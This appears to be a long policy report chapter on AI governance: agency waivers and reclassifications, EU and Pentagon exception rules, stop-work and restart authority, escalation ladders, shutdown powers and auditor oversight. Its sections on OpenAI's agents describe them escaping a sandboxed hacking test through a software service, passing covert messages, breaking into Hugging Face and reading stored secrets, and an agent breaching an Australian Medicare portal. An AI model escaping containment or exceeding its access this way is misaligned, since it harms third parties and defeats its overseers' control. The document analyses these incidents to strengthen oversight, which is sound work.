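Agencies have disclosed very few waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline, and most did not mention waivers in their inventories. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. Its Chief AI Officer had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need the waiver.

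Agencies need waivers for requirements they have not met, and several had not met them all. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the system's independent review as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency had one high-impact system in use that did not yet meet every requirement. A tax inspector general later examined five high-impact systems in use at the Internal Revenue Service and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The service agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

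*OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems* (Jamison, 2026) reports that auditors found Department of Agriculture officials had not put minimum safeguards in place by OMB's deadlines. Under M-25-21, a high-impact system that does not meet a required practice must stop unless it has a waiver or is an exempt pilot. None of these accounts mentions a waiver for the systems involved.

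Other agencies relabeled systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems across the government and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but decided were not.

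Many of these decisions may be right, since a tool that helps staff draft emails is unlikely to be a principal basis for denying anyone a benefit. But outsiders can judge a decision only if the agency explains it. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security downgraded a visa database, explaining that officers use it as a search tool and do not base decisions principally on its output. Its customs agency downgraded an identity system for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had published, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

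The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies in August that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* describes such assessments as OPM's own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and leaves each agency to decide. But if a model ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 files, the ranking is the main reason the other 480 did not get the job.

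Some of the figures look worse than they are because OMB required an answer about independent review only for fully deployed systems. AI Analytics finds that agencies reported a completed review for only 37 of the 445 high-impact systems and gave no answer for 318, but many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 high-impact systems in the count, but by April only 90 were in use, and it had filled in the safeguard fields for all of them. It had also withdrawn four systems from use, as OMB wants agencies to do when a system does not comply.

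The small number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are complying. An agency that grants a waiver has to admit publicly that it is missing a safeguard, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. An agency that reclassifies a system must also publish a summary and its reasons, but it admits no missing safeguard, and M-25-21 requires neither the 30-day report nor the yearly certification. Officials will prefer to reclassify because it is easier, even when they believe the system is safe. The benefits agency should require the same approvers and the same yearly review for waivers and reclassifications.

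A few agencies have made waivers harder to get. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Langevin found that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, sends each request to a senior board as well as its Chief AI Officer. A board provides a useful second opinion if at least some of its members are not waiting for the system under review. Stricter waiver rules will also push more officials towards reclassification unless agencies tighten the rules for that too.

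### Exceptions in Europe and at the Pentagon

The EU gives the decision to a regulator outside the organisation that wants the exception. Under Article 46 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority can allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. The authority needs a justified request and an exceptional reason of public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets, so clearing a backlog of benefit claims would not qualify.

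The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. Before granting it, the authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, so the company gets more time to prove compliance but must still comply. The authority must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. The weakness is that the authority must judge whether the system complies before the assessment is finished.

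In an emergency, police and civil protection services can start using a system before requesting permission. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. This gives them a strong incentive to ask only when they expect approval, but discarding the results does not reverse an arrest already made because of them.

The US Defense Department gives the authority to approve waivers to a higher official instead of an outside one. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Only the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews, and only in cases of urgent military need. The Deputy Secretary cannot waive the legal review. The benefits agency could likewise list safeguards that nobody may waive, such as an applicant's right to appeal.

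In January 2026 the same department, under its new name, took almost the opposite approach. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The team removing these blockers can take problems to the Deputy Secretary, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

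The board has the kind of conflict of interest that the Columbia investigators wanted to remove. The under secretary who sets it up also receives monthly reports on how quickly the department's leading AI projects are being deployed. Hegseth's strategy does not say what would justify a waiver, and it does not require waivers to have an end date or be published. The board cannot set aside an act of Congress, but many of the department's safeguards are only policy, including Directive 3000.09. Hegseth did not exempt that directive, so it is unclear whether the board could waive a weapons review that the directive reserves for the Deputy Secretary.

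The case for such a board is reasonable. If two offices demand separate security approvals for the same software, someone should be able to waive one of them quickly, and in a war the delay could lead to deaths. But removing a duplicate form is very different from removing a test, so the department could let the board handle paperwork and send requests to skip testing to an official who has no deployment targets.

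### Changing the rule instead

An organisation that expects to miss a requirement repeatedly may prefer to change it. Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause developing more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under that version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

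Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest security measures without government help. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work.

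The argument about competition is plausible, but it could justify dropping almost any safeguard that takes time. It also came from a company that stood to gain from continuing. The board must approve changes to the policy, so the managers who build the models could not make this change alone. But the directors are also responsible for Anthropic's commercial success.

Waivers would have left a clearer record. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and issued a waiver each time it wanted to continue without adequate safeguards, stating the model, the missing safeguard, the reason and an end date. Readers could then have counted the exceptions. Under the new policy, they have to work out from the risk reports whether a model would have triggered a pause under the old one.

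A company that expects to waive a commitment every time should not keep advertising it. NASA issued six consecutive waivers before Challenger, which made a constraint appear to be in force when it was not restricting anything. Anthropic at least announced and explained its change, which is more than some federal agencies have done when reclassifying a system.

Changing a rule is easier to justify when the reason applies to every system and no particular system is waiting for the change. Suppose the benefits agency finds that its caseworkers get 4 per cent of decisions wrong. The 2 per cent cap may then be keeping out a model that would make fewer mistakes than people do, and the agency head could reasonably raise the cap. But if the director's model has just failed with an error rate of 3 per cent, the agency should first grant or refuse a waiver for that model, then review the cap separately.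 If it raises the cap, it should publish the old and new figures together and report the model's results against both for the following year.

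## Assigning the authority to stop and the routes of escalation

The benefits agency has filled every role except that of the person who can stop the model. A model can start making mistakes at any time, not just when a waiver is due to end, and the first person to notice may be a caseworker with no power over it.

The agency could let many people stop the model but only a few restart it, and bar anyone who gains from running it from deciding alone. Restarting needs tighter limits because a mistaken restart exposes applicants to a fault that someone has already noticed, while a mistaken stop makes them wait and the agency can quickly undo it. However, letting more people stop the model will cause more false alarms, and a cautious official who alone can restart it might leave a useful model switched off for weeks.

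### Stop-work authority on offshore rigs

US offshore drilling has the most developed version of this rule. The industry's regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), introduced it in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers. The current text is in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2026).

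Section 250.1930 gives stop-work authority to everyone on the facility, including contractors. Any of them can stop work or refuse a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in a safe and orderly way, since abandoning a high-pressure well halfway through a job could cause an accident.

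Section 250.1931 gives one person "ultimate work authority", meaning the final say over what happens on the facility. Everyone must know at all times who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else. If several rigs work together, one person must hold it for the whole operation. Work can resume only when this person decides the danger has passed, and the decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable.

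The operator must grant the power to stop work "without fear of reprisal", teach it to new workers and review it at safety meetings. Workers can also report dangers directly to the regulator, as Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II* explains, so a manager who ignores a warning can be bypassed. The operator must post a notice telling workers how to report.

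The weak point is the restart, because the holder of ultimate work authority normally works for a company that loses money while the rig is idle, and nobody independent has to agree before drilling resumes. The benefits agency should therefore copy the power to stop, but also require a second signature from someone independent before a restart.

It would also need a trigger other than "imminent risk", which would rarely describe wrong refusals because they do harm gradually. A rig worker may be able to see or smell the danger, but no single letter from the benefits agency shows that the model's error rate has doubled.

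### What AI rules say about stopping

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that its overseers can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and promptly tell the provider and the market surveillance authority.

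| | Offshore rules | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can or must stop | Everyone on the facility | Assigned overseers can interrupt; the deployer must suspend | The agency |
| Trigger | Imminent danger to people or the environment | Reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or rights | A missing safeguard with no waiver |
| Who restarts | The holder of ultimate work authority | Articles 14 and 26 name nobody | The memorandum names nobody |

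The EU's trigger suits the benefits model best because it covers harm to rights and requires only a reason for suspicion. OMB's trigger is easier to check but less useful in an emergency. The benefits agency could complete every test and assessment M-25-21 requires and later find that the model had begun refusing eligible people. OMB sets no error rate at which the agency must switch the model off.

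Neither set of rules establishes who can restart the system, so if a deployer suspended it, the manager who bought it could restart it the same day.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much the restart matters. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and were supposed to have no internet access. They reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software, and also used it as a message board. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account OpenAI published the same day.

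| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Not public |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory | OpenAI took the service offline; no individual named |
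| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Not public |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | The agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert sounded, and OpenAI began stopping the tests | Incident responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym | No individual named |
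| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | No individual named |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved | No individual named |

Two groups inside OpenAI saw the message board before July, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know about the board. They fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

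Stopping the test on 27 June might therefore not have prevented the attack. OpenAI did stop the agents on 5 July, when it took the service offline, but it resumed testing before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Whoever approves a restart should first have to ask all the teams that have worked with the system what they have seen.

The advice of 27 June was still an avoidable mistake in hindsight. Stopping a test of a model that OpenAI never intended to release would have inconvenienced some researchers. It is unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves or only given advice. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the outside investigation did not cover that decision.

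Hugging Face had to defend itself in the meantime. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays this from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. (An earlier timeline in Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July.)

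On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first move to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute deadline for its most serious alerts. The safety, security and research teams receive a page and are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within that time that the alert is false.

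This is a good default because a test stops when responders are unsure. Before July, they apparently needed a reason to stop one. "Expected to" is weaker than "must", but OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the page. The company says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its account names few of the people who made the decisions, perhaps because the company still had to write these rules in August.

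### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with a partial stop, pausing its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

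On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs remained paused.

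Restarting in stages like this is sensible because low-risk research can continue while engineers secure the rest. But OpenAI itself wrote the new requirements, decided it had met them and restarted the run. It says the repairs went through its safety governance processes, and OpenAI (2026) said in July that its board's safety committee was overseeing the investigation. The company has not published who approved the restart on 28 August, what evidence they saw or whether anyone objected.

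A developer that decides when to pause its own work also bears the cost of pausing. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost", and experts estimated that computing for the attack investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might now release models on different schedules while both prepared to go public. Anthropic had just said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

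Both companies may have been right about their own models. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop under commercial pressure, but not that OpenAI would have stayed stopped if its requirements had taken six months to meet.

### The Medicare portal

The second case is about warning other people. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

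| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team found the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The team confirmed that the portal had a flaw | 4 |
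| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard of it | 4 |

The first delay, of 54 days, occurred because OpenAI did not detect the breach until it reviewed billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. The next delay, of 29 days, is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team knew about the breach while the people who could fix the portal did not. OpenAI has not said publicly who decided when to send the email. The agent's run had presumably ended long before, but someone else could still have used the flaw.

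OpenAI then wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and staff found it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, alerted other technology executives on Monday. It was reasonable to check the claim before telling the Prime Minister, but the national cybersecurity officials could have helped check it.

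Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Warnings based on partial information will sometimes be wrong, but OpenAI could have sent two lines on 12 August and the details later, which would have given Services Australia an extra 29 days to find the flaw.

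### An escalation ladder for the benefits agency

The agency should decide in advance what will trigger a stop, because the programme director will find it harder to call a number acceptable if everyone has already agreed that it is not. Suppose the agency makes the random check from the 90-day waiver permanent, with caseworkers redoing 500 decisions a week. If 18 mistakes in a week trigger a stop, the agency would catch an error rate of 5 per cent in about 94 weeks out of 100. At the permitted rate of 2 per cent, it would have a false alarm about once every 17 months.

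This would keep about seven caseworkers busy all year, and a week could pass before the count reached 18. People therefore need the power to stop the model without waiting for the statistics. A caseworker who sees three self-employed applicants refused for the same strange reason in one morning may have found the fault days before the sample would reveal it.

| Deadline after the first warning | Who acts | What they do |
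|---|---|---|
| At once | Any caseworker | Holds the suspect letters and others of the same kind, and calls the duty officer |
| 30 minutes | Duty officer | Keeps the hold unless the alarm is clearly false, and can stop the whole model |
| 4 hours | Internal reviewer | Checks a sample of cases and decides how much of the model stays off |
| 1 day | Programme director and head of civil rights | Arrange cover and decide together whether to restart |
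| 3 days | Agency head | Settles any disagreement between them, in writing |

The duty officer should be one of the analysts who work with the internal reviewer, so that the programme director does not write the officer's appraisal. The director can also stop the model. If someone misses a deadline, the matter goes to the next person in the escalation route and the model stays off. At each step, a named deputy must be able to act when the person responsible is ill or asleep. Every step must also be covered at weekends, because the model runs then.

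A restart should need the signatures of both the director and the head of civil rights at the one-day step. The director knows how badly applicants need decisions, and the head of civil rights is not under pressure to clear a backlog. Before they sign, the internal reviewer should tell them in writing what caused the fault, whether new tests show that it is gone, and which teams saw warning signs. If the cause is still unknown, they could restart the model only for types of application that the fault has not affected.

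Officials who can restart a system may be too careful, because people will blame them more readily for a bad restart than for a long queue. The deadlines also help prevent this, since after three days the agency head must either restart the model or explain to the oversight office why it is still off.

A caseworker whose manager tells them to drop the matter should be able to go straight to the oversight office or the agency's inspector general without telling the manager. Otherwise, a manager who is the source of the problem can prevent it from being escalated.

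People who stop the model in good faith also need protection, even when they turn out to be wrong. Good faith means that they honestly suspected a fault and recorded why. A caseworker who stops the model to avoid work has not acted in good faith, but someone outside the programme should decide whether that happened. The agency should not count false alarms against anyone in appraisals, or caseworkers will wait until they are certain of a fault before stopping the model.

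### What delays and false alarms cost

Averaged over a month, the benefits model makes about 1,333 decisions a day. If its error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, it makes 40 extra wrong decisions a day. If a warning takes nine days to reach someone who can act, as OpenAI's email took to reach the Prime Minister's office, the model will have made 360 extra wrong decisions by then. If the agency stops the model within four hours, the model will have made about 7.

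A false alarm also does harm, because applicants wait while the agency checks. We can compare the two harms by assuming that every extra wrong decision is a refusal that takes 60 days to reverse on appeal, that caseworkers provide no cover during a stop, and that the model clears the queue as soon as it restarts. If the check takes *n* days, 1,333 × *n* applicants wait an average of *n*/2 days, a total of about 667 × *n*² days. If the fault is real, stopping prevents 40 × 60 × *n*, or 2,400 × *n*, days of waiting.

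| Length of the check | Waiting that a full stop causes | Waiting it prevents if the fault is real | How likely the fault must be to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 19 days | 400 days | About 5% |
| 1 day | 667 days | 2,400 days | About 28% |
| 3 days | 6,000 days | 7,200 days | About 83% |
| 9 days | 54,000 days | 21,600 days | No likelihood is enough |

If the agency can check an alarm in four hours, a caseworker should stop the model even when the alarm is probably false. A full stop gets harder to justify the longer it lasts, because more people join the queue and those already in it keep waiting. After about three and a half days, a full stop causes more waiting than the fault would.

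The result depends on the assumptions. If appeals take 120 days, the stop would be justified even if the fault were half as likely. Some wrongly refused people never appeal, so the true harm from a fault is higher. But a stop can also do more harm than the average used here, because a few days without money can hurt a family with no savings more.

The last row of the table is a reason to replace a full stop quickly with a partial one. It does not justify leaving a faulty model running for nine days, which would also need a waiver of the 2 per cent cap. Doing all of the model's work by hand would take 667 hours a day at half an hour per application, or about 89 caseworkers. If the extra errors all fall on the tenth of applicants with irregular earnings, the agency could send only those applications to caseworkers, and nine could handle them. No applicant would then have to join a growing queue.

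If the agency does not yet know which applicants the fault affects, it could keep sending approvals and hold only the refusals. Some approvals would be wrong, and the agency might later ask for the money back, but fewer people would go without income in the meantime.

Automatic safeguards also cause false alarms. OpenAI warns that the monitoring it planned for Astra may sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. The person who wants the task done can then restart it without anyone else's approval. That is acceptable for a spreadsheet task, but it would be a poor rule for a model that decides who gets income support.

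### California's proposal for emergency shutdowns

All the powers described so far belong to people inside the organisation, and they may all fail if its leaders refuse to stop. California's expert panel proposed a state power for that situation in November 2026. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, sets out how it would work:

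- **Trigger:** officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
- **Extent:** they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- **Court review:** the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction.
- **End:** the state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, then investigate what happened.

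California has no such power now, and the legislature would have to create it. CalMatters reported that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

The least restrictive measure could be much milder than switching a model off. If a model were attacking other companies' computers, the state might order the developer to cut the model's internet access but let it continue other work, much as OpenAI did with its own research computers in July.

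The panel also wants developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The governor's executive order in September had raised the idea of having an independent body keep checking that such a "kill switch" works, according to TheWrap. OpenAI's experience supports these proposals, because a state order to stop a model achieves little if the developer does not know everywhere it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July the company found and shut down another version.

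The strongest objection to government shutdown orders is that the state could be wrong. Officials would have to act quickly on technical evidence they may not fully understand, and hospitals, businesses and government offices could lose a service before any judge had heard the case. A broad shutdown might also leave the target of an attack without a defence like the AI model that Hugging Face used to fight off OpenAI's agents.

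The state could order a developer to switch off its own computers, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A developer that fears a shutdown might investigate less or report later, and a governor could threaten a shutdown to pressure a company for other reasons.

The high threshold and court review partly address this by making wrongful orders less likely, but they also mean that the power would seldom apply. It probably would not have helped in July, because CalMatters describes it as a power for when companies refuse to act, and OpenAI did not know about the agents' attack on Hugging Face until it was over. The panel's proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours might help more in such cases, if the definition of an incident covers early warnings like the message board.

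The power is still worth having for the rare case when a developer knows of the danger and continues anyway. The legislature should add a fixed deadline for the court hearing, ideally within two or three days, because a wrongful stop does more harm the longer it lasts.

An order like this could affect the benefits agency even though its model poses no catastrophic threat. If the vendor built the model on a frontier developer's system, shutting down that system would also shut down the model, and the agency would have no say in when it restarted. Caseworkers would then have to handle all 1,333 applications a day, so the agency should know in advance where it could find 89 caseworkers and which applicants they would help first.

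## Checking that independence holds in practice

An arrangement can satisfy every rule on conflicts, pay and reporting lines and still fail. The benefits agency's approvers might never refuse a waiver, and caseworkers with the power to stop the model might never dare to use it. The internal oversight office should therefore look at what people in these roles do once the model is running. It can count several things, but each count has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

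### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | Possible warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adverse findings | It falls sharply or stays near zero | The system may have improved, and a timid auditor can keep the share up by reporting trifles |
| Findings left unfixed | Old findings stay open | The agency may close 19 small findings and leave the serious one |
| Redactions requested and accepted | The auditor accepts nearly all of them | An auditor who leaves out awkward findings gives the company nothing to redact |
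| Waivers approved and renewed | The approvers refuse almost none | Directors may drop weak requests before submitting them |
| Stops overruled | Managers restart the model over objections | A count of zero may mean that nobody tries to stop it |
| Staff moving between auditor and client | Auditors often leave to join the vendor | The count misses auditors who are still hoping for a job there |

Unfixed findings are harder to count than they look because an organisation can agree to a recommendation long before it acts. The New York City Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, issued 134 recommendations in the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies agreed to carry out 74 per cent of them in full and another 10 per cent in part. They had carried out about 58 per cent of all recommendations made since January 2022. The gap does not measure broken promises, because the two figures cover different periods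 and some newer recommendations may need more time. The benefits agency should count a finding as fixed only when the auditor has tested the fix, and should rank open findings by how many applicants they affect.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of their importance, because a single redaction could remove a report's main finding. In the Hugging Face investigation, the private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so Greenblatt and his two colleagues paraphrased some of the others. They still judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

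### When approvers grant 38 of 40 waivers

Suppose the benefits agency's approvers grant 38 of the 40 waivers that officials request in a year, or 95 per cent. That rate alone does not show whether the approvers sign whatever they receive or whether the internal reviewer talks officials out of hopeless requests, so that only good ones arrive.

The oversight office can learn more by asking an outsider to decide some of the waiver requests again. It draws 20 of the 38 approvals at random, removes the signatures, and mixes in the two refusals so that the outsider cannot assume every request was approved. The outsider should see only the evidence that the approvers had at the time, because a waiver that later went wrong will look worse in hindsight.

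Suppose the outsider would have refused 6 of the 20 approvals, or 30 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of underlying refusal rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. Agreement on all 20 would also be weaker evidence than it seemed, because the interval would still extend to about 17 per cent.

Even 12 per cent is too high to ignore, but it does not show that the approvers gave in to pressure. Careful people can read the same evidence differently, especially when a rule depends on a vague phrase such as "unacceptable impediment", so a second outsider should judge the same requests. If the two outsiders disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the approvers, the agency probably needs clearer criteria. If both would refuse the same six requests, the approvers have more to explain, particularly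 if most of the six came from one director just before a launch.

The first result is enough to justify reopening the six waivers immediately, because they may be harming applicants, but not enough to justify dismissing an approver. It also justifies reviewing the other 18 approvals, which would remove the sampling error for that year's waivers, and requiring an outsider to sign new waivers until that review is finished.

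### The audit of New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 defines who counts as an independent auditor of hiring software, but the definition has little effect if nobody checks whether auditors meet it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office is outside the city government, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

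The department reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department's reviewers didn't use its investigation workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

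The 17 problems are unconfirmed, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that half the companies broke the law. The department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, so the sample excludes employers that never commissioned an audit, which may be the worst cases.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

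The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. But a department that misses most complaints and finds one problem where another reviewer finds 17 would probably lack such evidence even if violations were common. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

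The benefits agency could copy the test calls. Its oversight office might put 20 fictitious applications with the same planted error into the caseworkers' queue, then time how long someone takes to hold the letters and reach the duty officer. If nobody does, the agency should not be reassured by its record of zero stops.

### Inspecting the auditors

Someone also has to check the auditor's work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) by George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board. The board must publish a report on each inspection.

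Mondaq's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* describes the board's two-part inspections of audit firms. One part covers the whole firm, including its independence, how it chooses clients and how it pays its partners, since pay influences their decisions on every audit. In the other part, inspectors re-examine individual audits, typically 50 to 60 a year at each of the "Big Four" firms.

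Inspectors choose which audits to re-examine by risk. A company that has just made a complicated acquisition is more likely to have its audit re-examined than one that has had a quiet year. This probably finds more faults, but it makes the share of faulty audits a poor measure of an audit firm's ordinary work. An inspector of AI auditors should pick some audits by risk and others at random, and report the two results separately.

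No rule requires anyone to tell a company's directors that inspectors found a fault in the company's audit, so the directors have to ask the audit firm. The benefits agency could avoid having to ask by including a term in its contract that requires the auditor to hand over any inspection finding about the auditor's work for the agency.

Showing that inspection improves audits is harder. The board's best-known figure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the Big Four, that share was 12 per cent in 2020, 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that it then fell to 20 per cent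 in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the share fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

The board inspected the Big Four throughout, and their results got worse for several years before they improved. The figures therefore cannot show what the firms would have done without inspection.

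The figures may not even show that audits have improved. Kramer calculates that the fall to 8 per cent is far too large to be chance, and that the recent trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. He suspects that the board has become more lenient in its inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The board's new chair and the commission's chief accountant had both worked at Ernst & Young, whose rate fell furthest, from 28 to 5 per cent. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about their old firm. He has no direct evidence of interference and admits that he is speculating.

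Some evidence goes against his theory. The Big Four also had a fairly low rate in 2020, and the board's acting chair announced better preliminary results in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026. A second team could help test the theory by re-inspecting some of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings, much as an outsider would re-decide the benefits agency's waivers.

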